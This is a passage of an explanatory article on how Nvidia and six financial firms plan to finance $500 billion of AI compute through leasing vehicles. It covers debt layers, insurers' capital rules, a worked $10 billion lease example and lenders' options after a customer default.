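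The borrowing limit would determine much of the lenders' risk. Suppose a vehicle buys $1 billion of servers, the customer defaults soon afterwards and the servers sell for $850 million. If the vehicle had borrowed $800 million, the sale would repay the lenders in full. If it had borrowed $950 million, they would be $100 million short. A lower limit protects lenders, but the vehicle then needs more equity, which costs more than debt and so raises the rent.

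The parties also gave no figures for fees. The financial firms might charge for arranging loans, managing investors' money or running the vehicles, and the customers would ultimately pay these fees through their rent. An annual fee of 0.5% on $500 billion, for instance, would be $2.5 billion. Whether a platform offers "attractive rates" therefore depends on the total cost of the lease, including fees, and not just on the interest rate.

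It is also unknown whether the memorandums restrict the firms' work with Nvidia's competitors. Any restriction on Blackstone cannot have been very broad, because two months after signing with Nvidia, Blackstone committed money to Broadcom's $63 billion deal for Anthropic.

### What the five investment firms offered

Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield and KKR mainly invest other people's money. Each contributed a statement to Nvidia's press release, but none mentioned an amount, a customer or a date. If the six partners shared the target equally, each would have to raise about $83 billion, which is about 8% of the $1.05 trillion that Apollo manages and 6% of Blackstone's more than $1.3 trillion. But most of the money these firms manage is already invested or set aside for other purposes, so they would need to raise new money or sell other assets.

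**Apollo** offered a "flexible, long-term capital base". It lends to companies ranging from safe to risky, and it owns Athene, which sells retirement savings products. Of the six, Apollo has the clearest record of financing Nvidia equipment, because it had already lent to the vehicles that lease Nvidia systems to xAI. Apollo also led the June loan for Broadcom's racks, so when it negotiated with Nvidia, it knew what a rival chip supplier had been willing to guarantee.

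**BlackRock** emphasised its ability to connect investors with infrastructure. Its chief executive, Larry Fink, said the agreement extended its existing work with Nvidia through the AI Infrastructure Partnership. Brush and colleagues reported that BlackRock, Microsoft and MGX, an investment vehicle of the United Arab Emirates, were among the firms that formed this partnership in 2024 to finance data centres, and that Nvidia committed to support it. The new platform would finance the compute inside data centres. BlackRock's clients could therefore end up funding both a data centre and its chips, and would then be exposed to losses on both if the tenant failed.

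Fink also told CNBC that the deals would offer "high credit quality". But they are meant to help companies that cannot borrow cheaply, so something other than the customer's own finances would have to protect the lenders, such as a large equity investment, a reliable tenant further down the chain or a guarantee from Nvidia.

**Blackstone** made the least specific statement. Its president, Jon Gray, expressed confidence in Nvidia and wrote that Blackstone remained an "enormous" investor in companies and projects connected to Nvidia. He named no existing joint venture and did not describe what Blackstone would do. The firm invests in property, infrastructure and credit, so it could in principle finance the building, the power supply or the chips.

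**Brookfield**, unlike a pure lender, owns and operates infrastructure, energy businesses and property in more than 30 countries. Its chief executive, Bruce Flatt, already called Nvidia a strategic partner that was helping Brookfield expand its AI factories, Nvidia's term for data centres that run AI. He described compute as a core part of Brookfield's AI infrastructure strategy and offered to "build and fund" more of it. Brookfield might therefore contribute sites and electricity as well as money, which would help a customer that can borrow to buy chips but has no powered building to put them in.

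Nvidia is a founding investor in **KKR**'s Helix Digital Infrastructure. KKR's co-chief executives, Joe Bae and Scott Nuttall, offered long-term capital, infrastructure experience and the ability to raise money in capital markets. They also wrote that "delivery, not ambition, is the hard part". They did not say whether Helix would borrow from the new platform, build for it or remain separate.

These ties help investors because a firm that has already financed Nvidia systems or data centres knows more than a newcomer about construction delays, electricity costs and how customers behave. But they also weaken Nvidia's argument that the plan isn't circular financing because the lenders are independent. The five firms decide separately from Nvidia and would put their clients' money at risk, which is a real check. But some of them already own assets that would gain from more spending on AI infrastructure,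 and KKR co-owns one business with Nvidia. A lender without such links might be quicker to reject a project.

### Why Goldman Sachs has a different role

Goldman Sachs is the only bank among the six. David Solomon, its chief executive, referred in the release to the bank's "investment and distribution roles". Goldman differs most from the other partners in distribution, which means selling debt to other investors.

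Goldman is positioning itself to be lead bookrunner on the plan's public debt deals, according to Brush and colleagues. When a special-purpose vehicle sells bonds, the bookrunner contacts possible buyers, collects their orders in a list called the book, recommends an interest rate and decides with the borrower how many bonds each buyer gets. To raise $20 billion for a vehicle, for example, Goldman could sell bonds to hundreds of insurers, pension funds and fund managers, including competitors of the other five firms. KKR also offers capital markets services and could do such work, but this work is a much larger part of the business of a bank like Goldman.

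Banks have reason to sell this debt instead of keeping it, because regulators require them to fund part of each loan with their shareholders' money, which makes very large loans expensive to hold for years. Insurers and pension funds have savings that they won't need to pay out for a long time, so they can more easily wait for a five-year lease to end.

Goldman would also earn its money differently. As bookrunner, it would receive a fee when the bonds are sold. A 0.5% fee on a $20 billion sale, for example, would be $100 million. Goldman would keep the fee even if the customer defaulted three years later, while investors who still held the bonds would take the loss. Goldman therefore has an incentive to complete many sales, although a series of bad ones would make it harder to find buyers for the next.

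Goldman would also be on the buyers' side, because its asset-management arm, which oversees more than $4 trillion, would earn returns on some of the debt. This creates a conflict of interest, since a higher interest rate would benefit the arm's clients at the borrowing vehicle's expense. Large banks have long had to keep these businesses apart, but the partners have not said how Goldman would handle the conflict in these deals.

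Solomon's stated aim was to "create a market for credit backed by NVIDIA compute". In such a market, investors could sell their bonds to each other before the loans were repaid, which would make them more willing to buy. This would require many deals with similar contracts, so that buyers could compare them without studying each from scratch. But the deals for CoreWeave, xAI and Anthropic each had their own structure.

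## How the money would be raised from investors

The six firms would supply little of the $500 billion themselves, because they mostly manage and place other people's money. If a fund lends $1 billion to a chip vehicle and gets back only $900 million, the fund's investors lose the $100 million. The manager loses some future fees, some reputation and part of any money it had invested itself.

Neither Nvidia nor its partners have named any of the investors. Nvidia refers only to "long-term institutional capital", so commentators have had to guess where the money would come from. Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* presumes it would come from insurers and pension funds. Gul (2026), in *AI's future runs through credit desks*, adds household savings and sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments.

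### Who would own the debt and equity

Life insurers are the most obvious buyers. They sell annuities, which turn a customer's savings into later income, and invest the savings mostly in bonds and loans. Three of the six firms control large life insurers. Apollo has Athene and KKR has Global Atlantic, as both state in the press release that Brookfield republished. Brookfield has bought American Equity Investment Life and American National, according to the actuarial consultancy Milliman. Blackstone has partnerships with AIG and Resolution Life, Milliman adds. It expects some managers to use these insurers' long-term obligations to invest in AI credit. In *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026), Axios expects the six firms to divide deals internally, with some using their insurance arms, others their credit funds, and others money that stays off their balance sheets.

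A manager that owns an insurer has a convenient buyer for the loans it arranges. *Life Insurers' Private Credit Investments and Annuity Market Share Capture* (2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, found that US life insurers held $849 billion of private credit in 2024, or 14% of their balance sheets. Insurers owned by private equity firms drove much of the growth in these holdings, and had more access to private credit because affiliated companies issued it. The growth in private credit accounted for 61% of these insurers' gains in annuity market share.

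However, insurers of this kind are too small to fund the plan alone. They held about $704 billion of cash and investments at the end of 2025, according to the draft *Macroprudential Risk Dashboard Summary Report* (2026) from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate. Buying all $500 billion of chip debt would take 71% of those holdings, so the platforms would also have to attract insurers and other investors with no link to the six firms.

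Pension funds could buy the same debt directly or invest through funds that the six firms manage. No one has published an estimate of their share. Credit funds, which pool money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy individuals, can take riskier loans than most insurers want.

Infrastructure funds are a more likely source of equity. According to peinsights, in *Apollo, Blackstone, Brookfield, and KKR line up behind NVIDIA in $500bn move*, BlackRock's existing AI partnership is seeking $30 billion of equity, for a total of as much as $100 billion with debt, and Brookfield has closed the first part of a dedicated AI infrastructure fund. At BlackRock's ratio, $500 billion of spending would need $150 billion of equity. It would need far less if the vehicles borrowed nearly the whole purchase price, as in Broadcom's June deal. Executives told Brush and colleagues that the Nvidia plan would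 focus on debt.

The remaining buyers are existing holders of ordinary corporate bonds, such as fund managers, banks and foreign investors, and they already have plenty of AI exposure. Voya's *Insurance Themes*, a mid-2026 commentary by an investment manager that serves insurers, put AI-related debt at more than 15% of the US investment-grade bond market. Many bond investors limit how much they lend to any one borrower or industry, so some may have to turn down new chip bonds even if they like the terms.

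### Private offerings and bonds

The most detailed account of how the debt would reach these investors comes from one unnamed person, whom Brush and colleagues quoted in August. The debt would be sold through private offerings and as bonds issued by special-purpose entities. A single entity could issue as much as tens of billions of dollars at a time. Twenty deals of $25 billion each would reach the target.

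No platform has disclosed its procedure, but private offerings of this kind usually follow these steps.

1. The financial firm agrees a lease with the customer, sets up a vehicle, and works out how much the vehicle can borrow against the rent and the equipment.
2. It divides the debt into layers and drafts the contracts.
3. A rating agency studies the lease, the customer and any guarantee. It often gives a private-letter rating, which goes to the investors and their regulators but not to the public.
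4. The firm offers the debt to a small number of large investors, who can read the contracts and ask for changes.
5. The investors sign, pay in money as the equipment arrives, and usually hold the debt until the vehicle repays it.

A bond sale reaches many more buyers but gives each of them less influence over the terms. The vehicle issues an offering document, one or more agencies rate the bonds, and banks collect orders, often within a few days. Goldman Sachs hopes to lead the sale for the Nvidia plan and to earn returns on some of the debt through its asset-management arm. Buyers can refuse or ask for a higher interest rate, but few can renegotiate the lease. In return, they can sell the bonds later if enough other investors want them.

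The vehicle also receives all the money from a bond at once. If it raises $20 billion at 6% and half of the chips arrive six months later, it pays about $300 million of interest on money it can't yet use, partly offset by what the idle cash earns. The vehicle can avoid this with a private loan paid out in stages, as Broadcom's lenders did. A platform might therefore use a private loan while the chips are arriving and then replace it with bonds.

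The two routes are not clearly distinct. Voya counts many Rule 144A bonds, which only large institutions can buy, as private placements, while other investors and journalists often treat them as part of the bond market. Bonds from Nvidia-backed vehicles could be "public" in the sense that hundreds of institutions buy them, even if individuals cannot.

### Layers, pools and standard contracts

A vehicle can attract both cautious and adventurous investors by dividing its financing into layers by order of repayment, as Broadcom's June deal did. The platforms have disclosed no such layers, but a hypothetical vehicle could fund $10 billion of spending with $7 billion of senior debt, $1.5 billion of junior debt and $1.5 billion of equity.

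| Total loss | Equity owners lose | Junior lenders lose | Senior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $2 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Nothing |
| $4 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $1 billion |

The senior debt can get a better rating than the customer would, because other investors would lose $3 billion before the senior lenders lost anything. An insurer might buy the senior debt at 6%, a credit fund might buy the junior debt at 9%, and an infrastructure fund might buy the equity, hoping for a higher return.

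Pooling can make the senior debt safer still. Axios expects much of the money to come from securitisations, in which a vehicle sells debt backed by many contracts or assets. Suppose lenders lose 30% of what they lent to any customer that fails. If they lent everything to one customer and it failed, they would lose 30% of the total. If they lent equally to ten customers and one failed, they would lose 3%, which a junior layer of 10% would fully absorb. If five failed together, they would lose 15%, which would use up the junior layer and reach the senior one.

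Five failures at once are more plausible here than in a pool of car loans because AI labs and AI clouds depend on the same demand, compete with the same large companies and rent similar equipment. Some AI clouds also mainly serve one or two AI labs. A rating agency that treated the ten customers' failures as independent would underestimate the risk to the senior layer.

If every deal used the same lease, definition of default and rules for selling equipment, an insurer would have to check only the customer and the price of each new deal, and rating agencies could reuse their methods. Nvidia calls the platforms "repeatable", which suggests that it wants standard terms, but the partners have published no common contract. Voya found the deals already on the market novel and varied in structure. It warned investors to look for terms that might let a customer end its lease early or a borrower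 repay later than planned.

### Why long-term investors might not find chips a good match

Insurers and pension funds owe money far into the future. An insurer that has promised a retiree $50,000 a year for 20 years would ideally own something that pays the same amount over the same period, so that it could keep its promise whatever happened to interest rates. Roytburg explains that data centres can appeal to such investors because the centres need financing for many years. A loan to a toll road or a power station can suit these investors for the same reason.

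Chips suit insurers less well, because lenders want to be repaid before newer models displace the chips. If a five-year loan is repaid in equal yearly instalments, the average dollar comes back after three years, and the insurer has to reinvest it. If the loan earned 7% and new investments earned only 4%, the insurer would earn $3 million less a year on every $100 million reinvested, while still owing retirees the same amount. A 15-year loan would solve this but would probably outlast the chips. The law firm BCLP considers it a mistake to treat a rack of GPUs like a toll road, and Gul makes a similar point about energy facilities.

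The mismatch is smaller for some buyers. Many annuities guarantee a rate for only three to ten years, and a five-year chip loan can suit them well. A platform with a steady supply of new deals would also let insurers reinvest their money when loans were repaid, though the new interest rate would depend on the market at that time. If AI demand had fallen by then, there might be few good deals.

Much of the attraction for investors is the interest. Private credit pays more than public bonds with a similar rating, and the difference can exceed 2 percentage points, according to Carmi Margalit of S&P Global Ratings (S&P Global, 2026). On $100 million, that is more than $2 million a year. Part of the extra interest compensates investors for holding something they can't easily sell, but part may compensate them for risk that the rating doesn't reflect. Investors can't tell from the interest rate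 alone how much is for each.

### Ratings and insurers' capital rules

Ratings affect insurers more directly than they affect most investors, because US regulators require insurers to hold more capital, their own money available to absorb losses, against lower-rated investments. An insurer may prefer an investment that pays 6% to one that pays 7% if the second ties up much more capital.

The NAIC's new capital charges for collateralised loan obligations, which are layered pools of company loans, vary widely by layer. From the end of 2026, they range from 0.04% for the highest-rated layers to 92.56% for the lowest, according to Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *NAIC Report*. Before other adjustments, a $100 million holding would need $40,000 of capital in the highest-rated layer and $92.56 million in the lowest. Residual layers, which receive whatever is left after the debt is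 paid, carry a 45% charge in all structured securities. An insurer would therefore have good reason to buy the senior debt of a chip vehicle and leave the residual layer to other investors.

These charges do not automatically apply to chip debt, but the NAIC is considering which other asset-backed securities to address next. Voya expects changes for those securities soon. An insurer that buys five-year chip bonds in 2027 may have to hold more capital against them before they mature.

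Regulators are also less willing to accept ratings without checking them. Lucas, citing the Financial Times in *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*, reports that the NAIC was reviewing insurers' data centre investments, some of which had investment-grade ratings while the buildings were still under construction. The review was to cover the builders' records of delays and cost overruns, and two things that matter just as much when financing chips: the tenants' finances and the exit clauses in their leases.

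Since January 2026, the NAIC has been able to override a rating that differs from its own analysis by more than three notches, Lucas reports. This leaves a lot of room for error. If an agency rated a chip vehicle's debt A−, the NAIC could override the rating only if it thought the debt deserved BB+ or lower, which is below investment grade. The NAIC is also working on a process for checking the rating agencies, which could lead it to stop accepting ratings from an agency that is persistently inconsistent.

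Another proposal could limit how the platforms design their debt. In August the NAIC suggested that some asset-backed securities should no longer count as bonds if the debt lasts significantly longer than the assets behind it, according to Debevoise's *NAIC 2026 Summer National Meeting* (2026). The regulators were concerned about pools that mix many kinds of collateral, and the proposal is not specific to chips. Five-year debt on a five-year lease shouldn't cause a problem. But 15-year debt sold to attract insurers and backed by a series of short leases might not count as a bond under such a rule.

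### How much private credit insurers already hold

Moody's calculated that US life insurers held about $807 billion of the least liquid kinds of debt at the end of 2025. This was 20% of their $4 trillion fixed-income portfolio, up from 18% a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *US Life Insurers Held $807 Billion of Highly Illiquid Credit* (2026). Moody's counted debt that had only a private-letter rating, had no formal outside rating, or could not be valued from observable market prices. The Chicago working paper's figure of $849 billion for 2024 uses a different definition, so the lower figure for 2025 does not show that holdings fell.

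If life insurers sold easily traded bonds to buy half of the planned $500 billion, their illiquid holdings would rise to about $1.06 trillion, or 26% of the same portfolio. Some insurers would take on more of the increase than others. Barclays found that private credit already exceeded 15% of holdings at some insurers linked to private equity, including Athene and Global Atlantic, according to Insurance Business' *US life insurers' private credit push is creating liquidity and concentration risks*.

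Illiquid debt becomes a problem for an insurer mainly when many customers withdraw money early and the insurer has to sell quickly. According to Baysinger and colleagues, S&P told the NAIC in June that the industry could manage several scenarios of private credit stress. In its August draft, the NAIC rated liquidity risk as low but credit risk as moderate to high, partly because of private credit. It also acknowledged that regulators have trouble measuring how much private credit insurers own. The AI-related portion is even harder to measure. New reporting rules for 2026 require insurers to disclose more about private placements, including their value and private ratings, according to the NAIC's *How State Insurance Regulators are Responding to Growth in CLOs* (2026).

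Indirect holdings further complicate the count. A rated note feeder is a company that invests in a fund and sells rated debt to insurers, who can then hold less capital than if they had bought the fund itself. Moody's warned that such structures save capital but carry untested credit risk, according to *Life insurers' fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny* (Rosanes, 2026). A platform could use feeders to bring insurers into a fund that owns chip equity or junior debt, though no platform has announced a feeder.

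Ratings can also fall after insurers buy the debt. Insurance Journal's *Data Centers Face Downgrade Risk Amid Local Pushback, S&P Says* (2026) reported that S&P warned in October of possible downgrades for data centres because public opposition was leading to moratoriums and cancellations. Chips earn nothing until they are in a building with power, so a delayed site could hurt the chip lenders as well as the building's owners.

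### Whether savers' money should pay for chips

Larry Fink of BlackRock presented the plan as an opportunity for savers. He told CNBC that the debt would offer high credit quality and attractive yields to investors who were "overinvested in equities", Brush and colleagues reported. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a pension fund that sells technology shares and buys senior chip debt gives up some possible profit for a more certain income. BlackRock would also earn fees if its clients invested.

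But the swap would diversify less than it appears to. By Voya's count, AI-related companies make up about 49% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A fund that moved money from the index into chip debt would still depend heavily on AI. Voya gives the example of an insurer that owns Meta's shares, its bonds, debt on one of its data centres, and debt on its GPUs. Four investment teams might hold these separately without anyone noticing the combined exposure.

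Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called it "nerve-racking" to bring in "safety-seeking assets", Roytburg reported. Insurance and pension money is meant to be safe, whereas companies that spend their own cash on AI risk their shareholders' money, and venture capital investors expect many of their bets to fail. In Stratechery's weekly summary, Thompson wrote that the plan might help AI companies last until their revenue can support their spending, but that it also "expands the blast radius of a bubble".

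Thompson also called this step completely new, which is only partly true. Insurers were already financing data centres before August, and Apollo had already lent against xAI's chips. The plan would make such lending much larger and more routine. How much savers would risk depends on what they own. A retiree with an Athene annuity is owed money by Athene itself, and would lose money only if losses were large enough to exhaust the insurer's capital. State guaranty funds would then usually cover up to $250,000. A worker whose pension fund lost money might also be protected, because the employer or taxpayers might have to make up the difference.

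Roytburg cites the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, who described the long-term idea as putting more private investments into ordinary people's retirement accounts and using the money to build data centres. If a private credit fund in such an account lost 10% on chip loans, the account holder would bear that loss directly, with no cushion to absorb it.

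## What the vehicles would own and who would pay to use it

Reporters have described a structure in which investors would fund a special-purpose vehicle, which would buy Nvidia systems and lease them to an AI company. None of the six firms has published a contract, so the steps below combine what an unnamed person told Brush and colleagues in August, Roytburg's description of the plan, and ordinary practice in equipment leasing.

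1. A financial firm agrees to fund systems for a particular customer, and the customer commits to lease them.
2. The firm sets up a vehicle, which raises debt from lenders and equity from owners.
3. The vehicle buys the systems, which go into a data centre.
4. The customer pays rent to the vehicle.
5. The vehicle pays interest and part of the debt, and the equity owners get what is left.
6. When the lease ends, the vehicle sells the used systems or leases them again, and repays any remaining debt.

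The systems serve as collateral throughout. Nvidia gets its money at the third step, while the investors wait years for theirs.

Nvidia may have some say over which deals go ahead. Axios reported that each firm would submit "allocation requests" to Nvidia, but didn't say whether these would be for chips, support against losses, or both. Control over chips alone would give Nvidia influence, because a vehicle needs chips to lease, however much money it has raised, and Nvidia can't make enough of them. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling next year, but that Nvidia expected growth of only about 70% because supply was limited.

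### The borrower and the customer

In a lease, the vehicle owes the debt and repays its lenders from the rent the customer pays. News reports often confuse these two obligations. *What Nvidia's $500 billion Wall Street deal signals about the AI boom* (Mealha, 2026) describes the money as something for AI companies to borrow against, but an AI company borrows nothing under a lease.

If the customer pays all its rent but the vehicle still can't repay its debt, the lenders can't claim the shortfall from the customer. Because the vehicle owns the systems, the customer's other creditors generally have no claim on them if the customer goes bankrupt.

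US and international accounting rules require companies to record most leases longer than a year as a liability, so leasing changes a customer's accounts less than some reports suggest. TNW's *Nvidia calms its own credit market*, for example, describes customers leasing GPUs without putting them on their books. A customer that promised $2 billion a year for five years would show a liability of about $8.2 billion at a 7% discount rate. This figure mostly excludes rent that varies with usage, so a customer could report a smaller liability by paying per use, but lenders could then rely less on the income.

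Lenders could skip the vehicle on some projects and lend to the customer directly. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that financing structures "will vary as this market develops", according to Gulf Times' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). Financial Times' *Inside the murky new AI chip economy* names two of the six firms, Blackstone and BlackRock, among lenders that accepted Nvidia chips as security for loans to AI clouds. If the customer defaults, a direct lender can often claim the customer's other property as well as the chips, but has to share that property with other creditors.

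The source of repayment also determines how investors should analyse a deal, according to *AI Credit*, a study by the rating agency KBRA. BCLP expects three kinds of financing to develop. Project finance relies on the income of one separate project, such as a data centre whose customers must pay for a fixed amount of capacity. Structured finance relies on leases and the equipment's value when they end. Corporate credit relies on a whole company's promise to pay. A chip vehicle could combine all three if it had a fixed lease, needed to sell the systems when the lease ended and held a guarantee from a large company.

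### Which customers could qualify

Nvidia named AI labs, enterprises and AI clouds as the intended customers. Pitcher and colleagues write that the start-ups range from OpenAI and Anthropic to smaller, weaker companies.

The executives who spoke to Brush and colleagues gave a slightly different emphasis, indicating that the plan would provide compute for Nvidia's largest customers. OpenAI fits both descriptions because it needs enormous amounts of compute and lacks the hyperscalers' profits. A small AI cloud also lacks those profits but is not among Nvidia's largest customers, and the platforms might make a few very large deals rather than many small ones.

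Hyperscalers are not on Nvidia's list, but they could still supply much of the money. Kress said that AI clouds were adding capacity for enterprises, start-ups, governments and hyperscalers that wanted more than their own data centres could provide. An AI cloud might lease systems from a vehicle and rent them to Microsoft, for example, whose payments would indirectly repay the vehicle's lenders. Gulf Times reported that three banking sources had told Reuters that each of Nvidia's deals might need either a guarantee or income from an investment-grade customer. The sources knew about the matter but were not among the original financiers.

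Even with a strong final customer such as Microsoft, lenders would still face the risk that the AI cloud fails. If the AI cloud went bankrupt, Microsoft's payments to it might not reach the vehicle promptly, so lenders would want those payments to go into an account they control.

AI clouds alone could use a large part of the $500 billion. Nvidia expects them to have 8 gigawatts of installed capacity at the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. At about $35 billion per gigawatt, the equipment cost in Broadcom's June deal, another 5 gigawatts would cost about $175 billion. Nvidia's systems may cost more or less, and AI clouds already have other ways to pay for them.

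Nvidia set no minimum standard for any of the five things each financial firm would assess. A lender would probably ask the questions below about two different customers.

| Subject | An AI lab that pays fixed rent | An AI cloud that resells computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Can it earn or raise enough to pay for five years? | Would it survive the loss of its largest client? |
| Demand | Will its own products need this much computing? | Which clients have signed, and for how long? |
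| Utilisation | Could it afford the rent if some systems sat idle? | What share of the available hours can it sell? |
| Cash flow | Does the rent exceed the vehicle's debt payments by enough? | Do client payments cover rent, electricity and staff? |
| Residual value | Could other companies use systems set up for this lab? | Would another AI cloud take over the systems and the clients? |

Utilisation matters most for the AI cloud. Suppose it rents out a GPU for $3 an hour and spends $18,000 a year on the lease, electricity and staff. If clients use the GPU every hour, the AI cloud takes in $26,280 a year. If they use it 60% of the time, it takes in $15,768 and loses about $2,200. Kress said that every cloud Nvidia serves was fully using its compute. That is encouraging for lenders in 2026, but they also need the AI cloud to have customers in the fourth and fifth years of a lease, when supply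 may have caught up with demand.

### Compute alone or the whole data centre

Reports disagree about what the vehicles would buy. The person who spoke to Brush and colleagues mentioned only compute. Roytburg mentions GPUs and data centre infrastructure. Mealha says the money could also pay for buildings and power supply, but doesn't name a source.

Nvidia's wording is consistent with both readings. The company calls the arrangements "compute financing platforms" in its press release, but in its blog post it promises access to "AI-factory infrastructure", which could include the site. Brookfield and Blackstone already hold such assets, according to w.media's *NVIDIA and six finance firms to mobilize over US$ 500 billion* (2026).

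Nvidia's other commitments suggest that sites will often be financed separately. It guarantees up to $3.5 billion of land, power and building obligations for some AI clouds' data centre leases, according to Kress's remarks in Jon Peddie Research. Its much larger guarantees in Ohio also cover land, power and buildings, for about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity that OpenAI will lease for 20 years. Nvidia has itself signed data centre leases of about 15 years, which it expects to pass on to other companies. These contracts all last far longer than the five-year equipment leases in Broadcom's deals.

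The reason is that buildings outlast chips. A building on a 20-year lease could house four generations of equipment on five-year leases.

A single loan for the building and the chips would be too long for the chips or too short for the building. Suppose a building costs $4 billion and the interest rate is 7%. Repaying the loan over 20 years takes about $0.38 billion a year, but repaying it over five takes $0.98 billion. The tenant would have to pay an extra $0.6 billion a year for a building that would still be useful long afterwards. If the borrower instead took out a 15-year loan of $8 billion against the chips at the same rate, with equal yearly payments, it would still owe about $6.2 billion after five years.

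Separate loans avoid this problem but make each set of lenders depend on the other's property. BCLP considers the investable asset to be the whole operation around the chips, including power, cooling, software rights, customer contracts and a capable operator. A chip vehicle might own only part of this and would need contracts for the rest.

### An illustrative $10 billion deal

This example is hypothetical, and no platform has announced these terms. A vehicle buys $10 billion of Nvidia systems with $8 billion of debt at 7% and $2 billion of equity. It makes equal payments at the end of each year for five years and then still owes $2 billion, a final sum that lenders call a balloon payment.

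The yearly payment is easiest to calculate by splitting the debt into $6 billion that the vehicle repays in equal instalments and $2 billion on which it pays only interest.

Instalments on $6 billion = 6 × 0.07 ÷ (1 − 1.07⁻⁵) = $1.463 billion

Interest on $2 billion = 2 × 0.07 = $0.140 billion

Total yearly payment = $1.603 billion, or about $1.60 billion

In the first year, $0.56 billion of the payment covers interest on the $8 billion debt, and the remaining $1.04 billion repays principal. Interest then falls each year as the debt shrinks, so more of the payment goes towards principal.

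| Year | Debt at start ($ billion) | Interest | Repayment | Debt at end ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 0.56 | 1.04 | 6.96 |
| 2 | 6.96 | 0.49 | 1.12 | 5.84 |
| 3 | 5.84 | 0.41 | 1.19 | 4.65 |
| 4 | 4.65 | 0.33 | 1.28 | 3.37 |
| 5 | 3.37 | 0.24 | 1.37 | 2.00 |

If the customer pays $2 billion a year in rent and also covers electricity, repairs and other running costs, about $0.4 billion a year remains for the equity owners after the debt payment. Over five years they get back roughly the $2 billion they invested, so their profit depends on what the systems are worth at the end. If the systems sell for $3 billion, the owners keep $1 billion after the balloon payment, for a return of about 12% a year.

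If the systems sell for only $1 billion, the lenders are $1 billion short even though the customer never missed a payment. The lenders could avoid this risk by requiring full repayment within five years. That would cost the vehicle $1.95 billion a year, nearly all of the rent, and leave the equity owners almost nothing until the sale. The customer would probably have to pay more rent to attract equity investors.

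The lease also has to last as long as the lenders expect. BCLP warns that a long contract doesn't help much if the customer can easily end it. If the customer left after three years without a penalty, the vehicle would still owe $4.65 billion and have no income. Equipment leases often prevent this by requiring the customer to pay for the whole term whatever happens.

### What lenders could do after a default

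Suppose the customer instead stops paying after two years, when the vehicle owes $5.84 billion. The lenders can find another customer to use the systems at their current site, move the systems to another site, or sell them. If Nvidia had agreed to support the deal, its payment would reduce any loss.

**Re-leasing** the systems would cover the original debt payments if the new customer paid at least $1.60 billion a year, a fifth less than the original rent of $2 billion. At $1.2 billion a year, the vehicle would fall behind on those payments. If the lenders agreed to wait and kept charging 7%, it would owe about $3.3 billion at the end of the fifth year instead of $2 billion.

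Moving the systems makes sense if the lenders lose access to the building or another site has a customer willing to pay more. But the vehicle has to pay for transport, installation and testing before it receives any new rent.

**Selling** ends the lenders' involvement soonest. They recover everything if the sale brings in $5.84 billion after costs, or 58% of the original price. The resale market determines whether two-year-old systems could fetch that much, and offering $10 billion of similar equipment at once might push prices down.

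In every case, each month without rent adds about $34 million of interest. BCLP advises that a deal should have enough cash available to survive downtime. A reserve covering six months of debt payments would be about $0.8 billion, which the vehicle would have to raise at the start on top of the $10 billion.

A customer's bankruptcy can cause further delay, because US bankruptcy law normally stops the vehicle from taking the equipment back immediately and gives the customer time to decide whether to keep the lease. In a reorganisation, a customer that keeps leased equipment generally has to resume paying rent after 60 days. An AI lab that needs the systems to serve its users has a strong reason to pay that rent, even while it stops paying other creditors.

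### Why the systems may be hard to move

Nvidia's case for lending against its systems relies on other customers being able to use them. The argument has some force, because many companies and cloud providers already run Nvidia's hardware and software. Vivek Arya of Bank of America told clients that GPUs were unusually easy to finance because they could be moved between operators, Roytburg reported. A custom chip that only a few AI labs can use well would have fewer potential customers. But lenders may not control the building that houses the chips, even when many customers could use them.

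The vehicle may own the racks while another company owns the data centre. If the customer stops paying for both, the landlord may want to keep the racks there until someone settles the debt, or clear them out for a new tenant. Chip lenders therefore usually want the landlord to agree in advance to let them enter the site, keep the power on, and use or remove the equipment.

Lenders may also want step-in rights, which let them take over a failing company's place in its contracts. They could then pay overdue electricity bills, hire a new operator and keep serving the customers who still pay. BCLP expects such rights to be central to these deals. For the rights to work, the landlord, power supplier and final customers have to agree beforehand to deal with the lenders or their chosen replacement. Lenders also need a replacement operator with the staff and skills to run a large cluster.

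The need for powered space limits where the systems could be moved. At the cost per gigawatt of Broadcom's June deal, $10 billion of systems would need roughly 300 megawatts. An Nvidia GB200 rack with 72 GPUs draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so many older data centres can't house one without major changes. Few suitable sites are empty when demand for AI is strong, but the lenders can then probably find a new customer for the existing site. If demand is weak, they may find plenty of space but few customers.

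Electricity costs also affect the rent a replacement customer will pay. BCLP points out that passing power costs to the customer protects the vehicle's income only while the customer stays. If newer chips do the same work with half the electricity, the vehicle has to lower its rent to compete.

The new operator also needs administrator access, software licences and continued technical support, some of which may belong to the failed customer rather than the vehicle. Someone has to remove the old customer's models and data securely. Nvidia could make the handover easier by agreeing at the start to transfer licences and support, but neither Nvidia nor its partners have said whether they will.

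Export rules can shut out foreign buyers. In April 2025, according to Nvidia's results that August, the US government told the company that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China, the market it had mainly designed the chip for. Nvidia's forecast for the quarter after July 2026 assumed no revenue from data centre compute in China, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia’s Q2 FY27 revenue rose 106% year-on-year to $96.2 billion*. Lenders therefore can't count on Chinese buyers to support resale prices, and the rules could change again during a five-year lease.

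Aircraft are easier to repossess than Nvidia's compute, although supporters often compare the plan with aircraft leasing. A leasing company can fly a plane to an airline in another country, and an international treaty gives creditors standard rights to recover planes in member countries. Gulf Times reported that bankers had told Reuters the market was not yet ready to treat Nvidia's compute as an asset like aircraft.

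## What the chips would be worth if a customer failed

If a customer stops paying, the lenders' loss depends on what someone else will pay to rent or buy the systems. In August, Nvidia gave three reasons to expect a good price. Its systems can run almost any kind of AI model, so other customers could take them over. Improvements to its CUDA software let chips do more work after purchase. Customers also still rent the A100, a chip from 2020, and some have committed to it for several more years.

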